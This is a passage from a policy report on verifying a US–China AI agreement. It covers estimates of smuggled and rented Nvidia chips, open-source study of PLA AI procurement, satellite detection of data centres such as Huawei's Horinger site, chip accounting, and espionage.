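Corvino and Zakaria did not compare results until both had finished, but the match between them is weak confirmation. Corvino's estimate would be 5.6 million chips if 10 per cent of the stock were in use, and 1.9 million if 30 per cent were. It is also an estimate of the chips that China has bought, whereas more than a third of Zakaria's total is chips that Chinese companies rent. Zakaria found only about 1.8 million chips inside the country.

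Even when a stockpile's location is known, it can be hard to decide whether to count the chips as China's. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's remark that there were few Chinese orders for the H200. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), but mainland developers could not use the chips until Beijing approved their import. If an agreement counted these chips as China's, they would add about as much to its total as all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

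### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so the 86,000 chips that Nvidia did locate may have served Chinese developers. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI compute. The share is 52 per cent according to ChinaTalk's figures.

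ChinaTalk called this part of its count "the mother of all uncertainties". Some of the uncertainty remains because American cloud companies have not disclosed what they know, though they hold some of the best evidence about Chinese computing. Zakaria asked the four largest how much of their computing power served companies based in China, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but it never put the rule into force.

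A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, should produce more records from companies that comply. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Operators must investigate who owns their customers, though computing for shopping and social media recommendations is exempt. The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except those for American-owned companies. Some customers may respond by hiding their ownership.

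ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because of long-distance communication delays. That probably overstates the limits of renting. The chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other, so they can be far from the engineers who control them. A limit on training would therefore have to cover every run by a country's companies, wherever the chips are, and inspectors might need access in Malaysia as well as in China.

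### What smuggling says about Beijing

Chip smuggling breaks American law but not any pledge that China has made, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would cheat on an agreement it had signed. Most of the institutions that C4ADS identified as buyers do have ties to the Chinese government or its defence industry, which suggests that the state is content to benefit from the smuggling. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. This helps to explain why so many dealers were willing to talk to foreign reporters, and perhaps why DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng could tell investors that his company could get "noncompliant" chips.

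The cases are better evidence of what China could do if it decided to cheat. Dealers and shippers who can bring in tens of thousands of chips could also supply an undeclared data centre. But the stockpile in Hong Kong suggests that Beijing can hold back a very large legal trade when it wants to. Stopping smugglers is harder, but if China pledged to limit chips, an open market in undeclared ones would be much stronger evidence of bad faith than it is now.

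Estimates of China's total compute are little use for checking a limit on single training runs. The 29,000 H100e needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP are less than 2 per cent of the chips that ChinaTalk counts inside China, so the total cannot rule out such a run. The estimates would be more useful for checking a limit on the number of chips in each country, but they are still far too imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled compute is about 1.3 million H100e wide, enough for 45 such runs at once. The estimates also don't show whether developers test their models, report accidents or keep people in control of weapons.

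American investigators have learned this much because the chips are American. They can demand Nvidia's sales records, as they did in the Megaspeed case, and prosecute people in American courts. They have no such power over Huawei, and by ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese-made chips already provide about half of the computing power inside China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so American chips will remain valuable to Chinese developers for some time. But if export controls push China to make more of its own chips, American officials will have fewer sales to trace.

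## Public documents on Chinese military and state AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertises publicly for much of the AI it wants to buy. It opened a procurement website in 2005 to promote "integrity, fairness and openness". *PLA Procurement Website* (Lewis, 2005) explains that China's leaders wanted less corruption and better equipment for their soldiers, and that reassuring foreigners had little to do with it. Today the PLA also advertises because it needs bids from technology companies that have never worked with it and might not otherwise hear about its contracts.

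Analysts combine these notices with other public documents, a practice known as open-source intelligence.

| Document | What an analyst can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | What a unit wants, sometimes with quantities and a deadline | Nobody may have supplied it |
| Contract award | The winner and often the price | The product may not work |
| Patent | A technical method and the inventors' employer | The device may not exist |
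| Military journal article | What researchers are testing or recommending | Commanders may ignore it |
| University page | Staff, laboratories and partners | The university can edit or delete it |
| Company record | Owners, founding date and capital | The real owners may be hidden |

### From notices to a dataset

Finding the relevant notices takes a lot of work. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. That is about 4.5 million in six months, of which only dozens explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

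*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes how researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre, search such a large set of documents. They start with a list of AI-related keywords and use one of OpenAI's smaller models to identify which notices concern AI. The model then translates these and extracts the main details. The researchers check a sample of its output by hand and consult the original Chinese text of the notices they analyse.

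CSET's broad definition of "AI-related" includes data labelling and hardware that might support AI, so the number of notices is larger than the number of AI systems. Some of the PLA's tenders about space are also hard to translate, because the Chinese word *mubiao* can mean either a military target or an object that software has to detect, and Probasco and colleagues could not always tell which the PLA meant.

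Headlines can also distort what these documents say. In November 2026 Southeast University in Nanjing advertised for tools that simulate attacks on 5G and wireless networks to test the networks' defences. ChinaTechNews covered the tender under the headline *China's Top Cyber Academy Solicits Automated 5G and Wireless Attack Systems* (2026). The same tools might also be used for real attacks, but the university had requested them for defensive testing.

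Outsiders often can't repeat these studies. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in Jamestown's work before publication, according to its report in the Taipei Times. Reuters' own search of notices and patents found that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei's chips, which supported part of Jamestown's account.

### What the studies found

CSET published its first large study of this kind, *Harnessed Lightning*, in October 2021. According to CSET's summary, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined nearly 350 AI equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. They found PLA units working on autonomous undersea vehicles and on ways to jam American sensors.

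The 2025 successor, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), used a sample eight times as large, with 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations, and the study examined in detail the 338 that had won at least twice. Almost three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. But state-owned companies and defence research institutes made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners.

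The contracts were small. The 2,090 with a published price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. The number of awards between May and December rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024 (McFaul and colleagues give 16 per cent). They could not compare January to April because they were missing a set of notices from those months in 2023.

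Probasco and colleagues also examined more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years. The PLA wanted software to find submarines, track satellites and advise commanders. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once, and another wanted a library of material in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Many projects had to be finished within three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than major programmes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

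These requests largely omit the steps where the pledge on human control of weapons would apply. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. Public tenders therefore reveal much about how Chinese software might find a ship but almost nothing about whether an officer must approve the attack.

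Papers and patents sometimes contain details that a company would leave out of its technical report. Scientists have to describe their methods to get published, even when those methods are awkward for their government. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. The review found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence work.

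Military journals are less reliable on how well AI works. Jamestown cites a paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology claiming that DeepSeek's design cuts training energy by about 40 per cent compared with models like GPT-4. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's energy use, so the university's researchers can hardly have measured the difference. Experts at a PLA artillery academy reportedly thought DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones and preferred the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the two have the same number of parameters, so either the experts or Jamestown's summary is wrong. The articles are better evidence of what PLA researchers disagree about. Some researchers worry that AI will give unstable tactical advice and weaken human oversight.

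### Counting state data centres

Public documents also cover the state's effort to build computing power. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the private intelligence company Strider and the American non-profit SCSP, identifies 207 data centres that Chinese sources called "intelligent computing" or "supercomputing" centres and described as used for AI. It includes only centres with Chinese owners that had been announced before March 2025. Of these, 106 were operating and 101 were only announced. A researcher at a government-affiliated institute had put the number built or under construction at more than 250 by mid-2024, so the survey may have missed some.

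Strider and SCSP added up the announced or operating capacity of 184 centres and got more than 750 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second). They concluded that China would easily beat its official target of 105 exaFLOPS for AI by the end of 2025. That comparison may be wrong, because a chip's speed depends on the number format. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), China's target uses a 32-bit format, in which an H100 runs at only about a fifteenth of its speed in common training formats.

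If the 750 exaFLOPS were also in the 32-bit format, they would equal about 11 million H100s, several times the number ChinaTalk later counted in China. If they were in a common training format, they would equal about 750,000 H100s, which is much more plausible. But 750,000 H100s would provide only about 50 exaFLOPS in the target's 32-bit format, less than half of the 105 exaFLOPS targeted. This conversion is rough because the ratio of performance between formats is different for Chinese chips than for H100s. To check a limit on chips, an analyst would need the number and type of chips in each centre.

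Strider and SCSP also found that 88 of the 856 organisations involved in the building programme, about 10 per cent, had ties to the PLA, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. A contractor's ties do not establish that a particular data centre does military work.

### Sixteen chips for a laboratory

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) describes a tender that shows how quickly inferences go beyond what a document states. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which American export controls barred it from buying. It wanted them to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with two language models, "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B.

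| Conclusion | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory wanted 16 H100s | Stated | The quantity and model are in the tender |
| It thought a supplier could get them | Strong inference | The tender would otherwise be pointless |
| It might retrain the models as well as run them | Weaker inference | The chips have enough memory for both |
| The work concerned stealth or the recognition of targets | Weaker inference | Both depend on how objects appear to radar and heat sensors |
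| The laboratory received the chips | Unknown | This would need an award notice and proof of delivery |
| Troops use the result | Unknown | A tender comes before any product |

The inference about retraining is based on memory requirements. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes in a common format, so two H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, can hold it. Retraining all of it by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, and 16 H100s have 1,280. But the laboratory might equally have wanted to run several copies of the model at once. The model was also probably built on an American one, since DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model of early 2025 was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

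McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, so the demand extended beyond one laboratory. They say they cannot assess how much of this hardware the PLA uses.

A group of 16 chips would be almost irrelevant to a limit on training. The treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, because that many would need almost five years to reach the treaty's training limit.

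### What does not reach the public record

None of these studies includes classified contracts. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract may then be invited to compete for private ones, or get one without competition. A project may disappear from the public record just as it starts to succeed. An analyst who sees a prototype but no later order can't tell whether the PLA abandoned the project or classified it.

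Meetings are even harder to interpret than contracts. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), two US House committees reported in November 2026 that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. What they discussed is unknown. The PLA also wanted to run DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi on isolated networks. Since all three companies have published weights, it could do so without their help or knowledge.

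Published doctrine may describe what officers hope to do, or what they want foreigners to believe. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* suggests comparing documents, the capabilities China is building, and its past behavior. An article about drone swarms deserves more weight if the PLA also buys the radios and holds the exercises. Although one tender would be easy to fake, thousands would be much harder, because real companies bid for the work and expect payment.

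### How access has narrowed

Foreigners have lost several important sources since 2021.

| Date | Change | What foreigners lost |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | China's Data Security Law took effect | Some providers became warier of serving them |
| April 2023 | CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, restricted foreign subscriptions | Dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data |
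| Spring 2023 | Providers of company data, including Wind and Qichacha, restricted foreign users | Easy checks on who owns a supplier |
| February 2025 | The government issued rules on military information online | Posts about undisclosed weapons tests, exercises and units |
| By February 2026 | The tenders in CSET's 2026 study were no longer accessible online | The chance to check the originals |

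*The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024) found that geopolitical tension was a principal cause of this difficulty. In May 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies, including CSET's, had helped provoke the restrictions on company data. Researchers who publish a finding can therefore lose the source it came from. Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual tenders because of their sensitivity. This may protect the source, but it means readers have to trust the researchers.

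Chinese military writing has become less useful too. Morris (2026) writes in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that the PLA's authoritative books on doctrine are dwindling or out of date, and that its newspapers are vague about how it would use AI in war. The US government has also restricted access to its translations of foreign newspapers and broadcasts. It provided them to the public for decades, but by 2020 people could read the successor service only on government-approved computers, a restriction Cheng (2020) complained about in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*. Morris wants the government to reopen the service to the public.

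The shrinking public record can also mislead analysts. In *Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy*, Brussee found that Chinese government bodies published more and more policy documents until the mid-to-late 2010s, and then fewer. Suppose the state issues 100 documents on military AI every year, but the share it publishes drops from 60 to 30 per cent. An analyst who counts only published documents will think the state's interest in military AI has halved.

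Analysts now save copies of pages before they disappear, and Hanso cites many official Chinese documents through an internet archive. Analysts also look for the same fact in several places, since a project missing from the PLA's site may still appear in a university tender, a patent or a supplier's advertising. In *Studying a Closing China*, Erickson recommends returning to the methods of earlier decades, when China was more isolated and scholars had to get more out of fewer texts. These methods take longer, so documents are becoming less useful for catching a breach early.

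### The military complex near Beijing

China is building a military complex south-west of Beijing that is about ten times the size of the Pentagon and appears to include underground construction. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, suggests that the complex could house a secret data centre for developing artificial general intelligence. Webster argues that heavy security would attract no suspicion there, that a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat, and that training works best on one large site.

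Webster says that he found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" in a preliminary review, which he describes as non-specialist. He adds that a government with such a programme would try to hide the evidence. Both statements are reasonable, but together they mean that a search could confirm the suspicion and never refute it, because finding no facilities would fit a well-hidden programme as well as no programme.

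As with Iraq's weapons, a search that finds nothing barely changes the suspicion of a hidden programme. If an analyst puts the chance that one exists at 5 per cent, and thinks it would have a 95 per cent chance of leaving no public trace, finding nothing lowers that 5 per cent only to about 4.8 per cent. With perfect concealment it would stay at 5 per cent. If searches never turn up false evidence of a programme, finding nothing can't raise the figure, so the absence of evidence is not a sign of good concealment.

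Webster's reasons show the site would be suitable, but so would many others. A Chinese analyst could say the same of any large American base with underground rooms and a good power supply. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* found that Chinese research on general AI is concentrated around Beijing, but that makes every secure building in the region slightly more suspicious, not just this one. The complex is also a poor hiding place in one respect, because foreign governments already have good reason to watch it.

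Supporters of the claim would have to make it testable by naming traces that are hard to conceal and saying in advance what would count against it. A large data centre needs power and cooling, which satellites might detect, as well as transformers, chips and engineers. Analysts could look for unexplained orders placed with suppliers, or for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying work on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that their governments must be building a bomb. He was right, but he could notice the change because he knew what those journals normally printed. As Chinese institutions publish less about everything, a gap on one subject becomes harder to notice.

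## Satellites, chip counts and the search for undeclared data centres

A large AI data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and its cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. In 1983, only governments had satellites good enough to spot the Krasnoyarsk radar. Anyone can now buy sharp images of either country for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

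### Finding and measuring a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group compiles its public directory of AI data centres. A search usually starts with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. If that gives only a rough location, the researchers look for freshly cleared land in free, low-resolution satellite images, then buy sharper images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large clearing there with buildings they recognised as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

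Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory:

- cooling units, usually with visible fans
- rows of backup generators, most of them diesel
- a substation, which in China is often inside a building of its own, with cables coming out

American permit records add detail. A builder normally needs an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application may give their number and capacity, the owner's name and a plan of the site. Many local governments put these documents online. But American developers can be secretive too. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that they often work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can, as Meta did with one called Wildcat LLC.

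Epoch AI then estimates the site's IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware itself:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The researchers work out each unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling capacity. The water flow listed in a permit for the site converts to about 212 MW.

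The method can produce large errors if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, and so calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them. Epoch AI reckons its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

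### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so its buildings are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, Cottier and Bye found four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

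They also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments while the blades turn. By August 2026, three of the four buildings seemed to be in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* expects the fourth to open in December, partly because the local government announced in September that the building's completion paperwork was done.

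The directory lists current IT power as 170 MW. Epoch AI reduces each building's capacity to allow for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the whole Horinger area. This gives about 217 MW for all four buildings, of which the three running buildings account for roughly 170 MW.

Satellites can't photograph the chips inside. Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They concluded that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the processing power of an H100, so the newer chips provide

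105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e.

The older chips bring the total to about 81,000.

| Input | Where it came from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling units | Commercial satellite images | Analysts can misidentify equipment |
| Opening dates | Moving fans, vapour, parked cars, an official announcement | A running building may be half empty |
| Share of racks in use | A published rate for the whole area | This campus may differ |
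| Type and number of chips | Huawei documents and Epoch AI's sales estimates | Nobody outside has seen the chips |
| Speed of each chip | Huawei's disclosures | Rated speed may exceed speed in use |

Anyone can buy or look up most of these inputs, and Epoch AI published its calculations. The result is still rough, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. *AI data centers updates* records that Epoch AI cut its estimate on 6 November from 89,000 H100e and 184 MW. If every rack were full, the three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e, well within the interval.

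Cottier and Bye compared Horinger with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which they call the largest in the world by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1.11 million H100e in August, so Horinger has about 7 per cent of that capacity. The range is 3 to 13 per cent across Horinger's interval, before allowing for any error in the figure for Colossus 2.

The difference in electricity is smaller, with Horinger's 170 MW equal to 18 per cent of Colossus 2's 946 MW. Colossus 2 uses newer Nvidia chips and gets about 1,180 H100e per megawatt, while Horinger gets about 480. An analyst who measured a site's power correctly but mistook Huawei's chips for Nvidia's would therefore overestimate its compute by a factor of about 2.5.

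Another site in Inner Mongolia is probably larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has 123,000 H100e and names ByteDance as its owner and user, but marks both attributions as speculative. Together the two sites hold about 11 per cent of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China, so most Chinese compute is elsewhere.

If Huawei used all of Horinger's operating chips for one training run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. Outsiders had much longer to notice the site, because 20 months passed between the first land clearing and the first building's opening. Satellites can therefore give early warning that a country is acquiring the means to break a training limit. But they can't show when it breaks the limit, because the cooling fans run regardless of what the chips are computing.

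### How visible each country is

Satellites are just as useful for checking American claims. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling. The Federation of American Scientists found similar mismatches between announcements and images at the original Colossus site and at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

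Documents make American sites easier to follow than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that its directory, in which most sites are American, covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage has improved quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used an earlier dataset that captured only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputer capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds in its charts based on Epoch AI's data, and it omits China from its chart of planned sites because there is too little information about Chinese plans.

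The difference in transparency between the two countries is largest before construction starts, when satellites have nothing to photograph but American permits may already describe the project. Once a large building is finished, outsiders can examine its roof in either country, but they may not know who uses the building because rental deals for particular sites are often secret.

### How small a site can outsiders find?

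Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100 equivalents, if nobody is hiding them. A site of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but gives off enough heat to need large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

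It is not proof, however. In a region with 100,000 small commercial buildings, 3 per cent would still be 3,000, and analysts would need other evidence to narrow them down. The percentages may also differ in China.

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need for a training run, again at 40 per cent of theoretical speed.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling seen from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
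|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Large and distinctive | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Unusual for so small a building | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Similar to other commercial buildings | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 290 days | 79 years |

Satellites are fairly well suited to checking a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a developer would need a noticeably large site to exceed it within a year. They are not suited to checking the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, because a site of 1,000 H100e could reach it in a month and would probably look ordinary from above.

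The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Even if the classifier could recognise half of all sites that small, it would miss four in a row one time in 16. Because the largest miss was 3.2 MW, the results don't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

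Finding a site in a large country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), sites below 100 MW are harder to find and may together use a significant amount of power. The 100 MW figure is ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold, though Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and has not tried to find every small one.

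Equating 10 MW with 10,000 H100e also assumes efficient chips. At Horinger's ratio, 10,000 H100e would need about 21 MW. A hidden cluster of Huawei chips would therefore be easier to spot than a cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips with the same computing power.

Electricity records could help, but only if the power companies shared them. A 10 MW load that never drops at night is unusual, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have such loads as well as data centres. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an average capacity of about 75 MW each. Seismic sensors can detect machinery underground, where cameras are useless, but they have to be close to it. They can therefore help confirm that a suspected site is real, but aren't practical for searching a whole country.

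All these estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They acknowledge that how much concealment can achieve is very uncertain and needs more study. The range includes the roughly 29,000 H100e needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so satellites alone can't guarantee that either government is keeping to even a fairly high limit.

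### Counting chips instead of buildings

A hidden cluster needs chips, so analysts can also ask how many chips are missing from the world's accounts:

largest possible hidden cluster = chips produced − chips accounted for.

Epoch AI estimates production mainly from the revenue that Nvidia and other chip companies report, then uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten take the following figures from its data.

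| Owner | H100e | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | Which company owns them, but often not where they are |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 million | The country of the owners, but not their names |
| Others | 3.36 million | A mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners |
| Total | 20.2 million | |

The last two groups add up to about 4.5 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these to their owners, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If so, no hidden cluster could be larger than that.

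That would rule out a secret project on the scale of several Colossus 2s but little else, because a million H100e could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. The missing million is also the difference between two large estimates, so if the production total were 5 per cent too low, the number of missing chips would double.

A bigger weakness is the cap's assumption that a chip with a known owner can't be part of a hidden cluster. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI could name the owners of 78 per cent of the chips but had found the buildings housing only 15 per cent. A company with 500,000 chips could install 50,000 of them at an undeclared site without changing the ownership figures. This matters most for the United States, where five companies own most of the world's AI compute. If one of them helped Washington break a pledge, its chips would still count as accounted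 for.

The accounts are vaguer for China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group, so it can't show which company might have some to spare. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total. Nvidia recorded those chips as sales to other customers, so the world total probably includes them under the wrong owner. If all of the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100e were in the "others" group, they would make up about a fifth of it.

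Timing adds more uncertainty, because Nvidia and other suppliers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customers, which may be companies that assemble servers. The chips may not be used in a data centre until weeks or months later, so a recently sold chip that an analyst can't find may still be in a warehouse.

An agreement could make the accounts much more reliable by tracking new chips from the factory. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips that existed before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking feasible because few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. But inspectors would also need access to the Chinese factories that supply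 Huawei, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Research that needs few chips

Satellites and chip counts are useful mainly for checking pledges about training runs or stocks of chips. They can't show whether a developer tested a model or whether a weapon needs a human order to fire. Satellite images might show that a data centre's fans had stopped after a serious accident, but the fans could also stop for routine maintenance.

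They are also poor at detecting research into better training methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose restricting such research as well as large training runs, because better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that restriction. It cites a study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to create about half of them. The study puts this at around 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight H100s could do in less than four days. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable", which is equally true in the United States and China.

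Larger experiments are easier to notice. Developers report that many ideas work well on small models but fail on big ones, so they need more chips to find out which ideas are worth keeping. Scher cites research that found several of the most important advances had different benefits at different scales. But developers could do a good deal of serious testing with more than 8 H100e and fewer than the 10,000 at which satellites become useful.

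Undetected research would also make training limits harder to check over time. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs a site of 100,000 H100e today would need one of about 11,000 after two years, close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same ability, and each reduction would make breaches harder to detect.

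Researchers may be easier to find than their computers. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, and many of them work for well-known companies. Tracking researchers will help less as AI systems take over more of the research, since anyone with the files can copy an AI system, and small ones can run on ordinary computers. For now, most of the methods he lists for uncovering a secret project depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

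## Espionage by both sides

Chinese secrecy would matter less if American spies could get past it. An intelligence agency can recruit people who know about a secret project, intercept messages about it, or break into the computers that run it. This might reveal things that no satellite image or company filing would, such as an order to exceed a training limit or the true results of a falsified safety test. But agencies hide their successes, so the public knows mostly about failures, leaks and accusations by the other side. Nobody outside government can use that record to estimate how likely spies are to discover such things.

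### American sources in China

By 2010 the CIA had recruited officials deep inside the Beijing bureaucracy, and its information about the Chinese government was the best it had been for years. The Irish Times' *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from May 2017, reports that China killed at least a dozen of the CIA's sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012, and killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 in all. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) puts the number executed at about 30, including people close to the sources. All these figures come from anonymous officials.

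Investigators never agreed on how China had found the CIA's network. Some suspected a traitor inside the agency. Others blamed officers who carelessly reused routes and meeting places, or thought China had broken into the system the CIA used to contact its sources. According to Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, the flaw in that system first came to light in Iran, which probably told Beijing. Goldman's *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested* reported the January 2018 arrest of Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former officer at the centre of the search for a traitor. Lee pleaded guilty the following year to conspiring to give China defence secrets, but the plea did not settle how the network was found.

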